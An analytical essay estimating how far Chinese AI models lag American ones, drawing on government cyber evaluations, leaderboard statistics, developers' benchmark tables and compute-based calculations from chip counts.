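The two figures are not directly comparable, because CAISI had changed its set of tests. It dropped ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had done badly, and with it the whole domain of abstract reasoning. It also added ExploitBench, a public test of how far a model can get in exploiting known flaws in part of the Chrome browser. GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent on it and Mythos Preview 57. Dropping ARC-AGI-2 probably made China look closer and adding ExploitBench probably made it look further away, so it is unclear how much of the two-month improvement is real.

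PortBench stayed in the test set, and GLM-5.2 made no visible progress on it, scoring 42 per cent to V4 Pro's 44, a difference well within the margin of error. GLM-5.2 was only about two points better than V4 Pro on SWE-Bench Verified and one point better on each science test. Its clearest gain was in cybersecurity, where it scored 39 per cent on CTF-Archive-Diamond against an estimated 32 for V4 Pro. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker on PortBench than Claude Opus 4.6, although Z.ai had placed it between the newer Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding.

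### How far behind in cyberattacks?

Both institutes have focused particularly on hacking. Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, so the lag is also how long defenders have to prepare before attackers can get today's frontier capabilities without restrictions.

AISI's July 2026 estimate that open-weight models lag by four to seven months rests mainly on a set of 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill, with five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier. V4 Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. This comparison may slightly overstate V4 Pro's ability, since *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, places it between Opus 4.5 and the older GPT-5.

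Both Chinese models did worse on AISI's *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks that a model has to attack on its own over many steps. The best-known range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. V4 Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been at the cyber frontier, so its lag on this test was longer than AISI's headline estimate. AISI gives these results less weight because it has only a few ranges. The short tasks are limited too, because only eight of the 70 are at expert level, where the newest models should differ most.

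The gap is now shorter than the six to ten months AISI measured in 2025, but that might not last. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability AISI had ever seen, and AISI warns that it can't use its estimate to predict whether open models will make similar jumps.

Kimi K3 was an early test of that question. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published a joint assessment on 23 July, a week after Moonshot released the model. These were the results:

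| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% on average |
| ExploitBench tasks with full code execution | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete runs of The Last Ones | – | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports the American average on ExploitBench. The most severe outcome on the test is full code execution, which lets an attacker take control of the target. Kimi K3 never achieved it, and that is more informative than its overall score, which includes credit for earlier stages of an attack.

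TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* points out that the later steps take longer and require more specialist knowledge, so reaching step 17 does not mean that Kimi K3 did just over half the work. Even the one complete run shows only that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it initial access. The range has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers built in a route to the end.

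The institutes call the assessment preliminary. They ran only a few tests because of how Moonshot's model was hosted, and Kimi K3's overall cyber rating depends on ExploitBench alone. They also switched off the American models' outer safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, to measure the models' full ability. Ordinary customers get the restricted versions, so the gap between what they can do with the American models and with Kimi K3 may be smaller.

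The assessment doesn't estimate the lag in months, but its results are compatible with AISI's earlier estimate. A model four to seven months behind the frontier in July would match American models from December to March, before the April jump. Kimi K3 would then be well below the newest American models even if China had not fallen further behind. Irregular, a private security-testing company, offers some support for a lag of months in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. At the end of 2025, no publicly evaluated model had solved anything on its CyScenarioBench test. Closed models began to do so in early 2026, and Kimi K3 followed in July. Irregular attributes the remaining gap more to reliability over long operations than to basic security knowledge.

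If the lag of four to seven months still holds, a Chinese model should have matched the April models in cybersecurity between August and November 2026. GLM-5.3, announced in August, was the first candidate, and Z.ai planned to hold back its weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But GLM-5.3 lagged by six to seven months on Epoch's cyber index, which would make it comparable to models from before the April jump.

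Neither government institute appears to have published a test of a newer Chinese model since the Kimi K3 assessment, so their results predate Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese model in Tom's Hardware's November report.

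## Leaderboards and developers' own scores

Public leaderboards and developers' own reports show the smallest gaps between China and the United States. One leaderboard put the best Chinese model 2.7 per cent behind the best American one in March 2026, and another put the gap at 3 per cent in October. CAISI, testing between those dates, found a lag of eight months. Much of the contrast comes from the units (percentages versus months) and the difficulty of the tests. Developers also choose what to test and how to report it, which makes the gap harder to judge.

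### Human votes on Arena

The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, claims that the performance gap between the United States and China "has effectively closed". The evidence comes from Arena, a website where people type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was rated 1,503, and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, was rated 1,464. The difference is 39 points, or 2.7 per cent of the lower rating.

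Arena calculates its ratings with a Bradley-Terry model, according to CodeSOTA's *AI Text Arena*. This method finds the ratings that best predict the votes. Arena's scale, like CAISI's, follows chess ratings, so the chance that a voter prefers model A to model B depends on the difference between their ratings *R*:

$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}}$$

A difference of 39 points means that voters comparing the two models should pick Opus 4.6 over Dola-Seed about 56 per cent of the time. CodeSOTA lists a margin of error of 6 points either way for Opus 4.6's rating. If Dola-Seed's margin is similar, the true figure is probably between 54 and 57 per cent. The American lead is small but unlikely to be due to chance.

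The 2.7 per cent has no such meaning. The formula uses only the difference between ratings, so Arena could add 1,000 points to every model's rating without changing any prediction, but the percentage gap would shrink to 1.6 per cent. Subtracting 1,000 points instead would widen it to 8.4 per cent. Similarly, 20°C is not "twice as hot" as 10°C, because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary.

The Next Web (2026) compounded the error by comparing the 2.7 per cent with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points on ordinary benchmarks in May 2023. The benchmark gaps are differences in test scores, which can't be compared with a percentage of an Arena rating. Fortune (2026) made the comparison on a single scale, on which GPT-4 had more than 1,300 Arena points in May 2023 and the best Chinese model had fewer than 1,000. With a gap of 300 points, voters should prefer the American model 85 per cent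 of the time.

The fall from 85 to 56 is a large and real improvement, but the starting point makes it look larger than it was. The Chinese model on Stanford's chart for early 2023 is ChatGLM-6B, a small model with about six billion parameters.

The gap had nearly vanished by February 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 was 5 points behind OpenAI's o1, but by March 2026 it was 39 points. Stanford HAI acknowledges that the gap fluctuated in between, but "effectively closed" is an odd description of a gap that grew over the period.

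The ratings also give a rough estimate of the lag. The best American rating rose from 1,405 to 1,503 in those 13 months, or about 7.5 points a month, so 39 points is about five months of progress. The same calculation on the ECI puts Kimi K2.5, the best Chinese model in January 2026, about six months behind. The ratings behind the headline about a closed gap are therefore consistent with a lag of several months.

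Votes can still understate a difference in ability, because voters reward only what they notice. If both models answer an easy question correctly, voters choose based on tone or layout, and the result moves towards 50–50 however much the models differ on hard problems. Developers can also train for voters' tastes. In a 2025 analysis summarised by Stanford HAI, Singh and colleagues showed that extra data from Arena-style comparisons improves a model's results on tests derived from Arena. They also warned that rankings become less reliable if developers can test variants of a model privately. In the best-known accusation of this kind, critics said in 2025 that Meta, an American company, had used specialised variants of Llama 4 to climb the rankings. Meta disputed this.

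### LiveBench and the ceiling effect

Bloomberg Intelligence's 3 per cent figure comes from LiveBench, a set of questions in reasoning, coding, mathematics and other subjects, marked by fixed rules. The Straits Times reported that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. The difference of 2.3 points is about 3 per cent of Anthropic's score. The gap looks larger when measured by points lost, because DeepSeek's model lost 18.9 and Anthropic's lost 16.6, a difference of about 14 per cent.

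Both percentages are legitimate here, because a LiveBench score of zero means that a model got nothing right. But they behave differently as scores approach 100. In this hypothetical example, the follower always makes twice as many errors as the leader:

| Leader's score | Follower's score | Score gap | Follower's errors compared with leader's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 60 | 20 points | 2 times |
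| 90 | 80 | 10 points | 2 times |
| 95 | 90 | 5 points | 2 times |
| 99 | 98 | 1 point | 2 times |

Because of this ceiling effect, the score gap almost disappears even though the follower still makes twice as many mistakes. The difference matters most on long tasks. Suppose a job has 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will finish 61 per cent of such jobs, but one that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time will finish only 36 per cent. Real models can sometimes correct their mistakes, so the effect is usually weaker, but it helps explain how two models can score almost the same on short questions and very differently on long tasks.

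Scores on some parts of LiveBench are much closer to the maximum than scores on others. AIgazine reported that, after an overhaul of the test around the start of 2026, the leading model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 94.5 in mathematics, 63.3 in agentic coding and 76.2 overall. When an average includes subjects in which the best models score almost the same, it understates their differences in the other subjects.

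The ceiling effect probably explains part of the fall in Bloomberg Intelligence's figure for the gap, from 15 per cent early in the year to 9 per cent in May and 3 per cent in October. If the leader scored 76.2 when the gap was 15 per cent, the best Chinese model scored about 65 and made 48 per cent more errors than the leader. If it had still made 48 per cent more errors in October, it would have scored about 75, roughly 10 per cent behind. The ceiling would then account for a little under half of the fall, and real improvement relative to the American models would account for the rest.

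That calculation assumes that the questions stayed the same. *LiveBench*, the paper that introduced the test, describes a design that regularly adds new questions so that developers cannot train on the old ones. Epoch AI's *LiveBench* notes that each release has its own fixed set of tasks. Scores from different releases are therefore not strictly comparable, and a series of percentages over nine months may mix releases.

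The 3 per cent also describes one Chinese model on one leaderboard. V4.1 Flash ranked sixth on LiveBench, and only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. In the same month, V4.1 Flash ranked 15th of 56 on an index from Vals AI (2026), an independent testing company, and no open-weight model ranked higher. Its rank varied widely across Vals AI's individual tests. It came first of 34 models on one and seventh of nine on another.

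### DeepSeek's estimate of its own lag

DeepSeek's estimate of its own position is fairly modest, even though developers have an obvious reason to exaggerate. In its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company puts V4 Pro about three to six months behind the frontier. The figure appears in a passage about reasoning tests, though news stories can easily present it as an overall estimate. V4 Pro did better on those tests than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and slightly worse than GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

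DeepSeek's coding results also suggest a lag of some months. The company collected about 200 tasks from its engineers' work and kept 30 of them as a test. V4 Pro passed 67 per cent, one task fewer than Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier and passed 70 per cent without its extended reasoning mode.

The larger results table in *DeepSeek-V4* shows the same pattern as CAISI's tests. On Apex Shortlist, a set of mathematics problems, V4 Pro scored 90.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89.1, but on the harder Apex set, V4 Pro scored 38.3 and Gemini scored 60.9. V4 Pro also trailed Gemini by 18 points on SimpleQA-Verified, a test of factual knowledge. DeepSeek published these weak results itself, so a reader who looks only at the narrowest gaps will think V4 Pro is closer to the frontier than DeepSeek does.

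The choice of rival models affects such tables too. DeepSeek compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 but not with GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in the same month as V4. GPT-5.5 probably came out too late to include, but the comparison would have looked worse for DeepSeek.

Scores also depend on the *reasoning budget*, the amount of text a model may produce while working towards an answer. DeepSeek tested V4 Pro with three budgets:

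| Test | No extended reasoning | High | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 7.7 | 34.5 | 37.7 |
| HMMT February 2026 (competition mathematics) | 31.7 | 94.0 | 95.2 |
| Apex (harder mathematics) | 0.4 | 27.4 | 38.3 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, changing only the effort setting moved V4 Pro's score by 30 points, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was less than 7 points ahead of V4 Pro at its maximum. DeepSeek also used high settings for the American models, but one company's "maximum" can involve far more computation than another's. scaling01 believes that Kimi K3 reasons less efficiently than American models, which a table of scores would not show. Leaderboards can also mix settings. In October 2026, Arena added GPT-6 Astra to its search ranking at maximum effort and Claude Opus 5.5 at medium, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

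### Moonshot's 35 tests

Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), includes results from 35 tests. The model scored higher than Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, and Claude Fable 5 on 12, with one tie. The Decoder counted about seven tests on which Kimi K3 beat every other model.

These counts depend on which tests are in the table. A developer whose model beats a rival on only 40 of 100 available tests could truthfully publish a table of 35 tests in which the model wins 30. Nothing suggests that Moonshot's selection was that extreme, but it was uneven. scaling01 notes that 24 of the 35 tests concern images or agent tasks, and that the table has no serious mathematics test, no test of long documents and nothing on cybersecurity or biology. Kimi K3 was weak at mathematics. In Epoch AI's early results on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, it scored below GPT-5.2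 Pro, which was seven months old.

Moonshot later published a longer list of results in its model card, *Kimi K3*. The list added a test of reasoning over long documents, on which Kimi K3 scored 74.7 and Fable 5 scored 70, so a missing test does not always mean the developer has something to hide. It also added CritPt, a test of research-level physics, on which Kimi K3 scored 23.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.3. The list still left out FrontierMath and tests of cyberattack skills.

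Counting wins also treats a lead of a tenth of a point the same as a lead of ten points. Six of Kimi K3's 12 wins over Fable 5 were by one point or less. Another win narrowed after the launch, when Moonshot raised Fable 5's Terminal-Bench score from 84.6 to 88.0, just below Kimi K3's 88.3.

Safety filters probably explain part of the widest win, a seven-point lead on the software test SWE-Marathon. When Fable 5 refuses a request, the older Opus 4.8 can answer in its place. These fallbacks affected 35 per cent of the tasks in Moonshot AI's evaluation, and the company acknowledges that they may have lowered Fable 5's score. On Moonshot's own coding test, GPT-5.6 Sol's filters blocked ten of 80 tasks. If those tasks were counted as failures, they could account for all of Kimi K3's eight-point lead over Sol. The government institutes avoided this problem in their cyber tests of Kimi K3 by switching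 off the American models' outer filters, which ordinary customers can't do.

Moonshot's results offer little support for the common suspicion that developers gain an advantage by running their models in software built for them. Kimi K3 scored 67.5 on the coding test DeepSWE with Moonshot's own agent program and 67.3 with the one used for the official leaderboard. On Moonshot's own coding test, it did slightly better with Anthropic's program than with Moonshot's.

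Training on test-like data is harder to detect. Without copying any test questions, a developer can write thousands of tasks of the same type, let the model attempt them and reward correct answers. This is legitimate training and may produce real skill, but the score will probably rise more than the model's ability at other work. scaling01 suspects that this is one reason Chinese models improved so fast on the Artificial Analysis index, since its tests cover visible skills that respond well to such training. Fresh questions, like LiveBench's, prevent memorisation, but developers can still train on similar tasks.

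American developers have the same incentives and also choose which results to announce. Stanford HAI links to cases where independent testers got lower scores than a developer had reported, including one about OpenAI's o3. Any bias from self-reporting therefore affects both countries' scores. It exaggerates China's position only if Chinese developers choose tests more selectively, or train for them more heavily, than American ones do. Moonshot's table of 35 tests it chose can tilt the comparison towards Kimi K3, but Anthropic's announcements can tilt it towards Anthropic's models.

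Some of the exaggeration comes from the press. Fortune (2026) reported at the launch of Kimi K3 that Moonshot AI claimed to have "substantially outperformed" GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot's announcement uses those words about a four-task experiment in which models sped up programs for graphics chips. The announcement puts Kimi K3 behind Sol and Fable 5 overall.

### The case for votes and everyday tasks

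Most people don't use AI to attack networks or solve research problems, so a test that separates the best models on very hard tasks may not help them choose one. El Financiero reported that Bloomberg Businessweek and Vals AI asked seven American and Chinese models to build a website for a fictional coffee shop, and that most of the sites worked perfectly apart from occasional design flaws. The seven included budget models from OpenAI and Google, so the task was clearly too easy to show which models are at the frontier. But it was enough to show a shop owner who needs such a website that several models will do.

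A programmer's test in which models build a chat application gives a similar result. AkitaOnRails' *LLM Benchmarks* (2026) gives Fable 5 a score of 96, Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5 95, and GLM-5.3 94. The programmer still does not put DeepSeek's models, including versions from July and August, in the same class as Fable 5 or Sol.

On some everyday work, Chinese models may be ahead. scaling01 reports that Kimi K3 led Arena's web development ranking, in which people compare web pages built by the models. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that evaluators preferred V4 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro for practical writing in Chinese by 62.7 per cent to 34.1. On 30 office tasks in Chinese, evaluators who did not know which model had written each answer rated V4 Pro at least as good as Claude Opus 4.6 in 63 per cent of comparisons. DeepSeek designed and ran the two Chinese-language tests, so they need independent confirmation,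 but they cover practical work in Chinese, which CAISI's nine benchmarks leave out and which matters to hundreds of millions of potential users.

The advantage seems to fade as requests get harder. On DeepSeek's most demanding writing prompts, evaluators preferred the older Claude Opus 4.5 to V4 Pro by 52 per cent to 45.9. Everyday users may notice a difference too. Moonshot AI acknowledges that Kimi K3 has a "noticeable gap in user experience" compared with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Ben Cera, whose American startup Polsia runs most of its work on a cheaper Chinese model from MiniMax, told Businessweek that he would use Anthropic if cost were not a problem.

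## Estimates from chips and computing power

Analysts can also estimate the gap from the computing power that goes into models instead of from what the models can do. Developers have improved their models largely by using more compute, so a country with much less of it should be behind, and the size of the shortfall roughly indicates how far. Developers can't inflate this estimate by training on test questions, and analysts can extend it to chips that nobody has made yet. Its weakness is the assumption that compute largely determines capability.

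### From a compute ratio to a lag

The calculation requires the ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's and the yearly growth in *effective compute*, which combines hardware with the quality of the algorithms. If a new training method gets the same result from half the computation, effective compute doubles on the same chips.

A follower with a sixteenth of the leader's effective compute is where the leader was when it had a sixteenth of today's amount. The lag is therefore the time the leader took to grow sixteenfold:

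$$\text{lag in years} = \frac{\ln(\text{compute ratio})}{\ln(\text{yearly growth in effective compute})}$$

If hardware grows fivefold a year and nothing else changes, the lag is ln 16 / ln 5 years, or about 21 months. If better algorithms multiply that growth by three, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year and the lag is about 12 months.

The two results depend on different assumptions about how algorithms spread. The lag is 12 months if Chinese developers get every new algorithm at the same time as American developers, so that they differ only in hardware. If Chinese algorithms are instead as many months behind as Chinese models, algorithmic progress cancels out of the comparison and the lag is 21 months. The true lag is probably between the two, unless Chinese developers have better algorithms than American developers.

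The best-known estimate of this kind comes from the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, the Institute estimates that the top American developers have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. It converts this into a lead of about 13 months, based on how capabilities have scaled with compute in the past. That conversion implies that effective compute grows about thirteenfold a year. If hardware grows four- or fivefold, algorithms account for the remaining factor of about three. The Institute's result is therefore close to the case in which Chinese developers get new algorithms immediately. If algorithms spread more slowly, the predicted lag would be longer.

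At fifteenfold annual growth, doubling the compute ratio adds about three months to the lag, so even a large error in counting chips has a moderate effect. But three months is still large compared with a measured lag of about seven months.

The formula also assumes that a company with a sixteenth of the compute trains its models with a sixteenth as much. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls affect individual training runs less than a whole AI industry. A company short of chips can put a larger share of them into one training run and serve fewer customers. DeepSeek seems to have done something like this, since it admitted that it lacked the chips to offer V4 Pro to most customers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. Doubling the share of compute used for training would cut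 a sixteenfold disadvantage in training compute to eightfold and the lag from 12 months to nine.

This has a limit, because developers also need compute to find out what works. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments, and that MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) spend much more on experiments than on final training runs.

### Sixteen times, or five?

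ChinaTalk presents the sixteenfold advantage as a ratio between leading developers, but 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit, presents it as a ratio between the two countries. Other country-level estimates are much lower. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that the United States has five times as much compute as China. It also cites reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025, and tentatively estimates that sanctions make their compute around 60 per cent more expensive. Together, the spending and price figures suggest a ratio of about 6.4.

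Estimates for individual companies tend to be higher. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, though both have fewer resources than Alibaba or ByteDance. Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team, put American developers' compute advantage at 10 to 100 times, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*.

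| Compute ratio | Comparison | Lag if Chinese algorithms are equally late | Lag if algorithms spread at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Countries (AI Futures Project) | 12 months | 7 months |
| 10 | Anthropic and two Chinese startups (Epoch AI) | 17 months | 10 months |
| 16 | Leading developers (Institute for Progress) | 21 months | 12 months |
| 100 | Developers, Lin's upper figure | 34 months | 20 months |

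The lags assume that hardware grows fivefold a year and that algorithms add a factor of three.

The ratio of American to Chinese chips is more useful when it compares leading companies rather than countries, because a single company usually trains each model. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, describe a Chinese industry in which dozens of developers share a limited supply. The leading Chinese developer therefore probably has a smaller share of its country's chips than the leading American one, which would make the ratio between companies higher than the ratio between countries.

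### Counting China's chips

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to count every AI chip that Chinese companies own or rent. Its unit is the H100 equivalent, a chip's speed divided by that of Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022.

| How China gets the chips | H100 equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
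| Chinese production | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Renting abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| **Total** | **2.8 million** | **1.8–4.8 million** |

The newsletter compares this with about 20 million worldwide. If the United States had access to all the rest, its advantage would be about six to one, or between three and ten to one across the range of estimates for China. The true ratio should be a little lower, because other countries also have some of the chips.

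The figures for smuggling and renting are the least certain. The newsletter estimated the number of chips smuggled in 2025 with a simulation that repeatedly drew plausible values for each unknown. The median rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after news broke of a plot by executives at the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on the compute China would need to train and run its models, also came to about 2.8 million. The close match is encouraging, but it may be partly luck because the margins are so wide.

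Measuring computing power in H100 equivalents can also mislead. China bought nearly 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, which count as only about 224,000 H100 equivalents because they are slow at arithmetic. But the H20 has fast memory and may be better than an H100 for running a finished model for users.

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use rented foreign chips for large-scale training, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. This is unconvincing, because the heavy exchange of data during training happens inside the data centre. 80,000 Hours describes how four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, the White House has claimed that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand.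 If that is true, one of China's best models was trained on the kind of compute that ChinaTalk discounts.

The count will also go out of date quickly. It leaves out the gaming and design graphics cards that Chinese companies have begun to use for AI. They bought more than a million of these in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours. Nvidia's new shipments will change the count more. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia alone will ship about 23 million H100 equivalents in 2026, more than the world total in ChinaTalk's comparison. Unless China gets at least a seventh of the new compute, the American advantage will grow. Rented chips are already harder to get, and Tom's Hardware reports that Zhipu AI has delayed releases because of new American rules on renting.

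### What Huawei can make

China's prospects of replacing American chips depend mostly on Huawei, its leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million of them in 2026, about a quarter as many as Nvidia. Because each chip is much slower than Nvidia's, Huawei's output would equal 880,000 H100s, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's total computing power for the year. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States produces about 50 times as much AI compute as China across all chipmakers. If each country had only the compute it produced, the formula would give a lag of about 17 months, even with algorithms spreading instantly.

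The tightest limit on Huawei's output is high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Half of Huawei's chips in 2026 will use a slower kind of memory, and another 430,000 will use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese factories can supply enough high-bandwidth memory for only about 240,000 chips. If Huawei used only this domestic memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply in 2028, it would reach only about 11 per cent.

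Manufacturing also limits Huawei. SMIC, which makes its chips, can't buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the process its Taiwanese rival TSMC uses for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million. Blablová and Rahman cite reports that fewer than half of SMIC's chips worked in 2025, compared with 90 per cent at TSMC on a similar process.

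Huawei does better at connecting chips, which matters because training a large model takes thousands of them working together. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. But Blablová and Rahman found that each connection has less than half the capacity of Nvidia's. Huawei's software is also less mature than Nvidia's, so its chips probably achieve a smaller share of their theoretical speed.

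Blablová and Rahman quote Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that China is "right behind us". Huang has an interest in saying so, since he wants permission to sell chips there, but some evidence supported him in 2025. The best Western chip was about ten times as fast as the best Chinese one in 2018, but only three times as fast by 2025. Blablová and Rahman still did not expect China to leap ahead, because it could not make enough chips and its developers preferred Nvidia's. Over 90 per cent of the 130 Chinese language models they examined, released between 2017 and 2024, had used Western hardware.

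The gap in speed has probably widened since then. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B300 has almost seven times the speed of Huawei's Ascend 950, though this ratio isn't strictly comparable with the 2025 study's because it is based on less precise arithmetic. Epoch AI expects the ratio to reach 17.5 in 2027. Huawei's chips compare better when price is taken into account. If the Ascend 950DT costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, Nvidia offers only about 3.4 times as much speed per dollar and the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

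Forecasters have underestimated how many chips Huawei would make. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* treated 800,000 chips in 2025 as a very aggressive assumption, double the highest public estimate. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made that many, though largely with foreign parts. This didn't overturn the Council's conclusion, because the Council had calculated that even 800,000 chips would give Huawei only about 5 per cent of Nvidia's computing power in 2025, and that the share would fall to 2 per cent in 2027 even if Huawei made four million.

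### Researchers, electricity, data and money

China has plenty of talent. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that more than half the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, judging by papers at NeurIPS, the main AI conference. But many of them work in the United States. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, cites a study of 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019. In 2025, 87 of them were still at American institutions. That is good evidence against a mass return to China, but the study doesn't cover graduates who never left, and 80,000 Hours reports that more and more graduates are staying in China.

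American developers pay more than Chinese ones, though estimates of the difference vary. Qian puts salaries at leading Chinese developers at roughly an eighth of American ones, while Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at DeepSeek earn about half as much as those at OpenAI and Anthropic after adjusting for the cost of living. Still, a shortage of talent is unlikely to be holding China back. Moonshot built Kimi K3 with about 300 employees, and even Anthropic, which lobbies for tighter chip controls, describes Chinese developers' talent as world-class.

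Electricity is China's clearest advantage, since the country generates about twice as much as the United States. Qian replies that industry uses almost two-thirds of it and that China has less electricity per person. The per-person figure is irrelevant, because a data centre needs spare power at its own site. Her stronger argument is that electricity can't make up for a shortage of chips. If all 2.8 million H100 equivalents in ChinaTalk's count were actual H100s, they would need about 2 gigawatts, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. Less efficient chips would need more, but still a tiny amount for a country of China's size.

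Electricity could matter more if chips stopped being the scarcer input. In the United States, that would happen if companies received chips faster than they could get power for them, leaving the extra chips idle. In China, it would happen if domestic chip production grew sharply, because cheap power would make it affordable to run large numbers of inefficient chips. AI Futures Project thinks China may make significant amounts of its own chips in the early 2030s if the United States keeps enforcing its export controls poorly, but perhaps not until the late 2030s if enforcement is strict.

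China's supposed advantage in data is weaker. Its government and internet platforms collect enormous amounts of information, but the platforms have little incentive to share it with each other. Qian reports that Chinese makes up only about 1.1 per cent of web content, so developers in both countries train their models on much the same, mostly Western, internet. Raw data also matters less than it did. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimates that post-training took about 5 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and projects that it will take 55 per cent in late 2026. Post-training depends on specialised tasks and examples, and China's industry for producing them is young.

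American developers also have more money. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance can fund AI from their other businesses, and the Chinese state subsidises chipmaking. But the state may not want to fund a race to the frontier. Kyle Chan testified to a US congressional committee in April 2026 that its goal was to spread AI through the economy, not to build AI with human-level general abilities. More money would help Chinese developers rent chips and buy training data, but they still couldn't buy chips that companies are barred from selling to them.

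### Why is the measured lag only half as long?

The measured lag averages seven months, roughly half of the 13 months that the Institute for Progress predicts from compute. In the formula, halving the lag is equivalent to taking the square root of the compute ratio. Chinese developers therefore perform as if they had a quarter of the Americans' compute instead of a sixteenth. Any explanation for the shorter lag has to account for an effect about as large as quadrupling their chips.

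Some of this discrepancy may not be real. The national ratio of five to one predicts a lag of seven months, which would eliminate the discrepancy. ChinaTalk also suspects that measuring from release dates understates the lag by about two months. But if Chinese developers get new algorithms late, compute predicts a lag of more than 13 months and the discrepancy grows.

One proposed explanation is that scarcity makes Chinese developers more efficient. In July 2026 SemiAnalysis called them "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier", and Moonshot released Kimi K3 within days. According to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs to*, Anika Somaia of Google DeepMind pointed out that Moonshot had built its own software, Mooncake, because it was short of chips. She argued that a small developer with good judgement can reduce the compute needed to train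 a frontier model, even if it lacks the resources to serve one. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, agreed that Moonshot's talent made up for much of its shortage, but added that Chinese companies can easily rent chips abroad.

DeepSeek-R1 may be an earlier example. Epoch AI estimates that it took about a tenth of the training compute of OpenAI's slightly better o1. But the figure for o1 is a guess, and R1's developers had the advantage of knowing that a reasoning model was possible.

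Epoch AI doubts that a shortage of compute makes Chinese developers efficient enough to close the gap. It accepts that a shortage can encourage risky ideas that save a lot of compute, whereas a company with an enormous training run has more to lose if an experiment fails. But finding better algorithms also takes compute, because researchers have to test whether an idea still works at a larger scale. Some inventions, such as the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, save more compute in larger training runs, so they help the richest developers most. Google and OpenAI produced the Transformer, the first reasoning models and much of the research on how performance improves with scale.

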